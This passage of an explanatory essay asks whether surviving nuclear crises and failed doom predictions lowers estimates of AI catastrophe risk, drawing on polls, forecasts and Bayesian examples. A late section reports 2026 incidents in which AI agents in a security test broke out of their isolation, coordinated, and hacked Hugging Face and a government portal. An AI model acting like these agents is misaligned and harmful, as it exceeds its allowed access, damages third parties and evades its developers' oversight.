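The first number is the yearly rate of events that could set off such a crisis, and the second is the chance that such an event does set one off. *P*₂ is the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and *P*₃ is the chance that a full-scale war follows. Hellman had no record to estimate *P*₂ or *P*₃ from, so he let each range from 10% to 50%. The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range that comes entirely from those two guesses.

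Even the numbers based on history are uncertain. Hellman counted three possible starting events, one of which became a crisis, which gives the 0.33. If one more had become a crisis, that number would have doubled. Hellman also calls the range a lower bound, because it covers only one way a war could start.

Barrett and colleagues studied a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. Their median estimate of the risk was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. They had data on American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 but had to assume that Russian procedures worked much the same way. They also had to decide whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm when relations were calm. If the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions in 1983, some of the model's inputs are too pessimistic for that period.

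The record does rule out part of this range. If the risk had been a constant 7% a year, the world would have had less than a 1% chance of getting through 70 years. But the risk was probably not constant, and a few very dangerous weeks could account for much of the total risk.

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin. They declined to estimate its probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war, and any figure would require too much guesswork. They suggested that the anthropic shadow makes the record look too safe. Thomas's argument counts against this, and so does the fact that many people would probably survive a nuclear war and be able to record it.

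Survival is an even weaker check on short-term risk estimates. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk of nuclear war before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing every year. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk rises from about 1% to 17% a year. Even at 17%, the world would have had a 58% chance of avoiding nuclear war in the first three years after the invasion.

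### How people judged the danger afterwards

Little systematic evidence exists on how living through a nuclear crisis changed people's views. McNamara came to believe that relying on nuclear deterrence indefinitely "will destroy nations". James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the 1970s, expected the United States to rely on it "more or less in perpetuity". Hellman treats these as opposite judgments about risk, but Schlesinger may have seen no alternative to deterrence. McNamara had also learned in the 1990s about the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, which gave him a better reason for alarm than the memory of a narrow escape.

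In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos studied the 1983 war scare and found that experiencing nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful. This fits the experiments in which people became cautious after seeing an escape as a disaster that almost happened. But the study covers only one period, and leaders can only react this way to close calls they know about. The Soviet submarine commanders left what had happened on B-59 out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962, and they kept it secret for decades.

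Despite the long peace, the American public still thinks nuclear war could happen. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50%. For someone with 50 years left to live, that implies a risk of about 1.4% a year, higher than Hellman's estimate. But people can believe in a danger without thinking about it much. Research in the 1980s found that many Americans thought nuclear war was likely, but few considered it one of the country's most important problems, except for a few years in the middle of the decade.

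## Do failed predictions of doom count against warnings about AI?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball reports that another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Critics, including John Mueller, answered that they had heard such warnings before. Mueller had already argued that experts overstated the danger of nuclear war.

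### The argument from past failures

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists a century of predicted catastrophes. After the First World War, prominent people said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau expected a nuclear war and wrote, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." According to Mueller, people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and when those fears subsided, AI was the only remaining source of alarm.

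The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), citing decades of fear about overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". Its examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine and the warning in the early 1970s that the Earth, now home to about 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion.

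These lists show that people have often been wrong, but not why they would keep making the same mistake. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor offers the explanation that much of the public came to expect technology to destroy civilisation after the First World War, and that this expectation outlived the particular arguments for it. People first feared the blast of nuclear bombs, then fallout across the whole Earth, and then a "nuclear winter" in which smoke from burning cities would block the sunlight. Fears about industry shifted similarly, from famine and exhausted resources to pollution and global warming.

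Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that each of these fears began with a sound point that some extreme would be fatal. Writers then went from saying a disaster was possible to saying it would happen soon, using scenarios and models that the more careful among them described as illustrations. Journalists, activists and novelists dropped the caveats. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster, most people lost interest, though nobody had refuted the original point. Landau-Taylor sees the same shift in warnings about AI. People have imagined dangerous machines for a century, and the current warnings add the claim that they will arrive soon.

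This is a stronger argument than a list of failed predictions, because it concerns how people come to believe in doom. Someone who keeps a conclusion after giving up the reasons for it probably never held it for those reasons. But the people making the arguments also changed. Although the zoologist Paul Ehrlich promoted both the famine and the nuclear winter predictions, a computer scientist who worries about AI need not have believed either. Landau-Taylor accepts that readers should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

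### How much a bad alarm can show

A mistaken forecast about famine is not obviously evidence about AI. One example shows only that somebody was once wrong, which everyone already knew. Anybody can also list warnings that proved right, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, which harmed millions of people while governments did little. The experiment with hand-picked company founders showed that such lists easily persuade people, even when they know the examples were chosen to be one-sided. A fair test would count all serious warnings and compare how many came true with how many did not.

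Even a fair count would mainly show how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose someone thinks a new technology has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and that experts would warn about 90% of catastrophic technologies.

| Share of harmless technologies that experts also warn about | Chance of catastrophe after hearing a warning |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 48% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 1% |

A long record of failed predictions can move a reader down this table, but only as far as the last row. There, a warning is like a smoke detector that goes off at random. It isn't evidence of danger or of safety, so the reader's estimate stays at the 1% they started with.

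Critics who argue that AI is safe therefore need some other evidence for a low starting estimate of the risk. If alarm carries little weight by itself, those who warn about AI have to persuade people with their reasons. Readers can examine those reasons whatever they think of Ehrlich.

### What became of the predicted disasters

The dry streets after a flood warning could have had several explanations, and so could the failure of these predictions.

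| Prediction | What happened | What this suggests about the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next great war will destroy European civilisation | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people | Right about the war, wrong about its scale |
| Overpopulation will cause mass starvation in the 1970s | Food became more abundant | Largely wrong |
| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Wealthy countries made industry clean up | Exaggerated, but people acted on a real problem |
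| A nuclear world war is inevitable | It has not happened | Wrong about inevitability, while the size of the risk remains in dispute |
| Computers will fail in the year 2000 | Engineers repaired the software and little broke | Right about the fault, while the harm it would have done is unknown |

Palladium counts pollution among the failed apocalypses, while crediting air scrubbers, lined landfills and the laws that required them for the cleaner air and water. The problem was smaller than the end of the world, but dismissing the warnings as pointless would have left the smog in place. Mueller makes a similar concession about nuclear weapons, endorsing a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If restraint prevented nuclear war, alarm may have helped, and the absence of such a war is weak evidence that a technology is safe without restraint.

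The year 2000 problem (Y2K) is a poor example of a baseless panic, because it was unusually easy to check in advance. Those who warned about it could point to particular lines of code. Engineers knew the fault and how to fix it, and they could set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke. The United States and Russia cooperated to keep a date error in their warning systems from leading to an accidental nuclear launch.

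Y2K is also a poor guide to how AI will turn out. Researchers have no agreed method for making a very capable AI system do what people want, and no set date on which they will learn whether their fixes worked. If no disaster comes, some of them will probably say that their precautions prevented it. To support that claim, they would need records like those of the Y2K engineers, showing which dangerous faults they found, what those faults would have done, and how they removed them.

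In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues looked more systematically at 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which critics had said that the authorities were guarding against a minor or nonexistent danger. Few turned out to be false alarms. Many of the others involved a real risk, an unsettled scientific question, or an alarm that had never led to regulation.

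That result should make people suspicious of lists of famous false alarms. But the cases reviewed were hazards to health and the environment, most of them far smaller than the end of civilisation. A reviewer with less sympathy for regulation might also have sorted them differently. And the cases counted as "not a false alarm" include unsettled ones, which haven't been shown to be true alarms.

### Only survivors make lists

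Every list of extinction predictions that anyone reads will consist of failures, because no one would be alive to read it if one of the predictions had come true. Some people conclude that the list is no evidence at all. Defenders of the anthropic shadow draw a similar conclusion about the record of natural disasters.

This reply works only for disasters that leave no one, or almost no one, alive, so it covers few of the examples that critics use. Mass starvation in the 1970s or a war that ruined Europe would still have left billions of people to write about it.

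Even for those disasters, survival is some evidence about the risk, for the reason Thomas gave about volcanoes. People who have survived a dozen threats of extinction can reasonably conclude that most of those threats had much less than a 50% chance of causing extinction, though they may still have been serious.

But surviving those threats is evidence about AI only if AI resembles them.

### Choosing the comparison

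How reassuring past failed predictions should be depends on which reference class one chooses. The counts below are invented and include only predictions that failed.

| Predictions counted as similar to AI warnings | Number of cases | Chance that the next one comes true, by the rule of succession | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All predictions that technology will cause doom | 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
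| Those that many relevant experts supported | 8 | 10% | 31% |
| Those that also had a worked-out mechanism | 2 | 25% | 78% |

A critic can cite the first row and a worried researcher the last, and both calculations are correct. The figure rises from 1.9% to 25%, even though none of the predictions came true, because a smaller group contains less evidence and leaves the rule closer to its starting assumption that every probability is equally likely. The 25% therefore mostly reflects how little evidence there is. Narrowing the comparison removes a reason for confidence in AI's safety without yet providing a reason to think AI is dangerous.

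There are good reasons to leave out many of the 50. When the Large Hadron Collider was about to start, a man with little training in physics sued to stop it because he feared it would create a black hole, but physicists agreed that the machine was safe. With AI, many leading researchers are worried. Early fears about railways and electricity were mostly about injury, madness and electrocution, so they are a poor comparison for warnings of extinction.

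Expert support doesn't guarantee that a prediction will come true, though. Morgenthau was a leading scholar of international politics, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned of exhausted resources and ruinous pollution, was based on a computer model. The mechanism behind a warning can also be real without the disaster following. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, for example, but the predicted nuclear war has not happened.

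How AI would cause a catastrophe remains in dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to organise others around this danger. As Palladium describes his argument, a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity while pursuing its own goals, and researchers could prevent this only by matching its goals exactly to human ones on the first try. Each part of that argument is open to question, including the assumption that one failure would be final.

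Critics and defenders also have to agree on what counts as a prediction coming true. No past warning has come true if the standard is the end of civilisation, but the record is mixed if millions of deaths are enough. People who said after 1918 that the next great war would bring mass bombing of cities were right, and so were the epidemiologists who expected another deadly respiratory pandemic. Warnings about AI also range from extinction to terrorists using it in an attack, so showing that predictions of extinction always fail does not show that the lesser warnings will.

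### Who gains from the warnings?

Some critics think warnings about AI deserve even less weight than earlier ones because AI companies profit from them. Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings advertise the product's power, since a system that could wipe out civilisation sounds capable of routine office work such as answering email. He grants that the risks may also be real. Ball goes further and says the industry has imposed the story of AI doom on the public, helped by journalists who assume that the people building the technology know best.

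The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million.

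There are interests on both sides of the debate. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups have promoted attacks on people who warn about AI, though he accepts that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

Alexander gives good evidence against the claim that executives invented the danger to sell shares. That evidence does not rebut Serazio, who thinks a warning can work as advertising even if no one intends it to. But if sincere warnings also sell software, their effect on sales is not evidence of whether they are true.

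Ball's complaint is harder to dismiss. Academics and former employees read many of the same books as the executives and go to the same conferences, so a thousand worried researchers have not made a thousand independent judgments. Kokotajlo gave up $2 million, which is good evidence that he believes what he says, but people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. An executive's claim that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, is not evidence if the executive would have made it either way.

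### Have warnings about AI already failed?

Critics also accuse AI researchers of raising false alarms about AI itself. But it is hard to find specific predictions of a catastrophe by a date that has now passed. More often, critics point to people who asked for precautions with models that then did no great harm. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests for the largest AI models, some opponents said safety advocates had feared models a hundredth of that size, then a tenth, and had been wrong both times. Asking for a test is different from predicting that the system will fail it. Still, if advocates propose strict rules for models that soon look harmless, people may reasonably trust their next proposal less.

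The best-known dated forecast is "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out in November 2026 that 2027, the authors' "most likely" year, was about six weeks away. That was their estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, rather than for the killing. If 2027 passes without such an AI, that will count against their timing, and less directly against their view of what would follow.

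Sceptics have also made failed predictions. In 2022, GPT-3, an early language model, could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) recalls predicting that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and a later OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the motion of fluids. In 2023 Pinker had again doubted that progress would be exponential.

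If a poor record counts against people who predict doom, it should also count against people who wrongly predicted that AI would stall. Their mistake was about what AI can do, though, and someone can underestimate its abilities and still be right that it won't exterminate anyone. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by the view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. One of his reasons is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This argument is about how intelligent systems work, so its strength doesn't depend on whether past predictions of famine or other catastrophes failed.

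### Keeping score

Mueller objects more sharply to warnings that come with a probability. If AI has not destroyed humanity in ten years, he says, people who gave a 10% chance of it can announce that they were "90 percent right". They would be wrong to boast. One common method scores a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

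| Stated chance of catastrophe | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If ten years passed without a catastrophe, forecasters who had given it a 10% chance in that period would score slightly worse than those who had said zero, and far better than those who had said 90%. Mueller is right that a single 10% forecast can hardly be proved wrong. Someone who at first thought the 10% and 0% forecasts equally likely to be correct should still think afterwards that the 10% forecast has a 47% chance of being correct.

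It takes a long record to show that a forecaster exaggerates, because a severe danger can be worth warning about even when it is improbable, and many of a good forecaster's warnings will therefore come to nothing. A forecaster who warns of 20 unrelated dangers, giving each a 5% chance, should expect one of them to happen. If none does, that is only weak evidence that the forecaster exaggerates, because there was a 36% chance of that result if the estimates were right. After 60 such warnings without a disaster, the chance would be under 5%, and people would have good reason to think the estimates were too high. Ridiculing forecasters after one failed warning would discourage good ones as well as bad ones, but excusing every failure would let anyone keep raising alarms indefinitely.

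This works only for people who state probabilities and dates. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three without saying when. A year without extinction can't contradict that estimate, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no dates. That may be an honest admission of ignorance, but critics are entitled to ask for something they can check. Worried researchers could say which lesser events they expect first, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers against its developers' wishes, and how likely each is by a certain year.

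### A dose that keeps rising

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same advice about 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time the patient takes the dose without harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

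Scott Alexander gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug because no one knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it without harm, then keeps raising the dose and dismissing the doctor's warnings because the earlier doses were fine, and eventually dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might be unsafe, so the harmless doses didn't prove the warnings wrong. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake about AI when they treat each harmless new model as a refutation of those who urged caution. Each model is more capable than the last, so the safety of one is limited evidence about the next.

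A simple calculation shows how limited the reassurance from failed predictions is. Suppose AI will advance in ten steps, and someone gives a 50% chance that no step will be catastrophic and divides the other 50% evenly, so that catastrophe has a 5% chance of striking at each step. Five steps then pass safely. That rules out half of the dangerous possibilities, leaving 25 percentage points for catastrophe and 50 for safety. The chance of catastrophe at any of the remaining steps is now 25 out of 75, or 33%, down from 50% at the start. But the chance of catastrophe at the very next step has risen from 5% to 5 out of 75, or 6.7%.

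So the critics are right that five safe steps should make people less inclined to believe in the danger at all. But the doctor's defenders are also right that the next step is riskier than the first was, because if there is a fatal dose, the patient must be getting closer to it.

The second conclusion does not hold for every repeated warning. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so each Republican term that passes without a dictatorship should lower one's estimate. The size of the drop depends on how confident Penny was. Suppose someone is equally inclined to believe Penny, who says there is a 90% chance per term, and a friend who says there is almost none. After three such terms, that person's estimate for the next should fall from 45% to 0.09%. If Penny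 had said 2%, it would fall only from 1% to 0.97%.

Alexander compares AI to the drug because he thinks AI will surely become powerful enough at some level to do serious harm, for example by hacking important systems. That is plausible for harm of some kind, but while every drug has a fatal dose, nobody has shown that every path to more capable AI includes a step that kills everyone. Developers may also add safeguards as AI becomes more capable, much as a patient's tolerance may rise with the dose. The example's 50% chance of no catastrophe allows for these possibilities, and someone who finds them more convincing should start with a higher figure.

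The result also depends on which steps people expected to be most dangerous. Everyone in the table starts by giving catastrophe a 50% chance. The second person puts half of that chance on the first two of the ten steps, the third puts half on the last two, and both spread the rest evenly over the other eight.

| When the person expected catastrophe | Risk of the first step | Chance that danger lies ahead, after five safe steps | Risk of the sixth step |
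| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally at any step | 5% | 33% | 6.7% |
| Mostly early | 12.5% | 24% | 4.8% |
| Mostly late | 3.1% | 41% | 3.7% |

The first chatbots did not cause a catastrophe, so people who thought they might well do so should be much calmer now. People who always said the danger would come from machines far more capable than humans have learned much less from the models released so far. Critics should check what these people predicted before counting those models against them.

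## How have experts and the public judged AI risk as systems were released without catastrophe?

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI companies have released increasingly capable models, and none has caused a catastrophe. Students who kept installing phone apps without coming to harm began to ignore the warnings. If the public is becoming habituated to AI in the same way, its concern should have fallen since 2023. A modest fall would be reasonable. Habituation could not easily explain a rise.

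To track concern about AI, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that wording affected the answers. When one survey offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% of people chose it, leaving fewer to take a side. Our World in Data (2026) counts two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources on long-term trends in opinion about AI.

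### A dip and a recovery

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more from 2025.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
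| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by 10 points in about 20 months, as one would expect if people were getting used to a danger that had done no harm. It then regained most of that drop in half a year, even though more capable models were still being released without a catastrophe. The late 2024 and June 2025 polls each questioned about 1,100 people, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the fall but could explain part of the recovery.

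YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser leaves opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. A constant bias would distort the measured level of concern more than the trend, but the bias can change if the mix of people on the panel does.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned by September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same AI releases without catastrophe, so those releases alone cannot explain why their views diverged.

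Pew Research Center asks more broadly whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The wording has not changed since December 2022, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% that month to 52% in summer 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026.

A third series, from Gallup, looks more like YouGov's. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes towards AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten people in the 2026 survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

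Habituation might explain the dips, but it should not cause a steady decline if the danger keeps changing. Each new AI model may renew people's attention, much as the changing phone warnings kept students more careful. People also worry about AI for reasons besides catastrophe, such as jobs, and a chatbot that threatens no one's life can add to those worries. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

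Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about it. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of them expected mainly negative effects, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Harmless experience may have reassured the heavy users, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. People who say they know a great deal about AI, however, seem more concerned about extinction. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of them were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 36% of respondents overall.

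Polls that ask about AI and extinction together can also create some of the concern they measure. In April 2023, YouGov found that fewer Americans were concerned about human extinction in general (43%) than about several specific causes of it, including AI. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about extinction from AI is concerned about extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, avoids this problem by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. In its latest survey, 34% of Americans named AI unprompted.

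Many people who believe in the danger do not treat it as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Americans held a similar view of nuclear war for much of the 1980s. A poll that measures only belief could therefore miss a decline in attention.

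### Does having lived through the Cold War matter?

If people who lived through the nuclear danger became more relaxed about new threats, older Americans should be less worried about AI than younger ones. McClain and Park report Pew's results by age.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
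| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The national figure was flat, but concern rose 13 points among the youngest adults and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The fall looks like habituation, and most people in that age group are old enough to remember the last years of the Cold War. But people over 65, who lived through more of it, were the most concerned in 2026.

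YouGov found the opposite when it asked about extinction in April 2023. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned that AI would end the human race. This fits the idea that surviving the Cold War made people calmer, and YouGov's question addresses catastrophe more directly than Pew's question about daily life. But older people were less concerned about human extinction from any cause, perhaps because they expect to die before it could happen.

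Age groups differ in generation, stage of life, job prospects and where they get their news. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, for example, rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Age may not explain much of people's concern about AI anyway. In Clearer Thinking's study of concern about 16 AI issues, a statistical model that included demographic traits explained only 8% of the differences between people. Only spirituality and being a woman had a noticeable effect, and both effects were small.

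A better test of the Cold War's effect would compare people of the same age who experienced it differently. Researchers could ask whether people who grew up beside a missile base, or who did nuclear drills at school, now judge AI differently from classmates who moved away before the drills began.

### What experts expected, and when

AI researchers did not become noticeably calmer in the one case where a repeated survey question allows a comparison. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Katja Grace and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and it was the same in 2023, when 1,321 researchers answered the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that the 2023 average was higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high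 figures.

The researchers did change their minds about timing. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later they moved that date to 2047. They had seen new models do more than expected without causing great harm. Unexpected progress can make a danger seem closer even as the lack of harm makes it seem less likely.

Forecasts of AI progress that people can now check have often predicted slower progress than occurred. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Generalists with strong forecasting records gave it a 2.3% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Kestin and Soares add that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted in 2021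 that it would take over a decade longer.

A single surprise is too little to judge forecasters' calibration by, but these forecasters also underestimated AI on other tests of mathematics and general knowledge. These errors are not independent, because one unexpectedly good method of building AI can improve results on many tests at once.

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters said they expected highly capable AI much sooner than they had before. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario and published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before, even the one who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding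 up research at one company.

Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

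The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These revisions do not show experts growing complacent. Forecasters may instead have given too much weight to a few months of breakthroughs, as people buying insurance do with a recent flood. People who announce a dramatic change of mind also get more attention than those who keep their old forecast. And these forecasts are about when powerful AI will arrive, not what it will do.

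### Why nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet

In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the generalists gave 0.38%. The years since provide almost no evidence about which group's estimate is more accurate.

If each group's risk were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, humanity's chance of surviving the first four years would be 99.85% on the specialists' forecast and 99.98% on the generalists'. Someone who thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right in 2022 should therefore have shifted by less than a tenth of a percentage point after those four years. If the forecasters expected most of the danger to come later, surviving those years is even weaker evidence about which forecast is right.

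More time would help only a little, because survival to 2100 is very likely under both forecasts, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to score them.

Forecasters can test themselves on events that come sooner than extinction, such as the mathematics medal. The specialists did better on that question, but this does not make their extinction estimate right. In its early results, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

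### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An August investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal, though the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

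Whether these incidents count as near misses depends on which disaster is meant. The agents did break in, but nobody has shown that the July attack could easily have become a catastrophe. It is more like the damaged O-rings on the space shuttle, because it showed that some steps towards a disaster could happen. People who take the resilient view will notice that the attack was discovered and its effects were limited, while those who take the vulnerable view will notice that the agents got past their isolation and worked together. OpenAI took the vulnerable view when it called the attack a "warning shot".

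The incidents did not clearly change public opinion in either direction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March before the incidents, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 53%. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll with different wording.

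These questions may be too broad to detect a reaction. Someone could be alarmed by runaway agents without expecting AI to harm their own daily life. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

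Other polls suggest that concern did rise in September, when researchers issued several public warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. A poll taken in September cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the break-in two months earlier. YouGov (2023) had previously recorded a 10-point rise in the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival, after leading figures in the field compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

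CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. People can hold these views without having changed their estimate of the danger.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A week earlier, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Paris Call may owe as much to the September warnings, or to plans that diplomats had already made, as to the attack.

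### Low risk, but for which reason?

METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, published on 20 October 2026, shows how the same absence of catastrophe can support two different conclusions. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good goals.

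Readers could reasonably be reassured because an outside evaluator agreed that the risk was low, or worried because the main reason it was low will disappear as models improve. In the flood example, the street stayed dry because the river was low, so nobody learned whether the levee would hold.

The difference matters most for the future. In the invented figures below, the risk is the chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, times the chance that it can, times the chance that the safeguards fail.

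| Why the risk is low | Model tries | Model is capable | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once the model is certainly capable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited capability | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Strong safeguards | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Both models are equally safe today, and a long record without harm would look the same for either. As they improve, the first becomes 100 times as dangerous and the second only twice as dangerous. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on safeguards working equally well against a more capable model.

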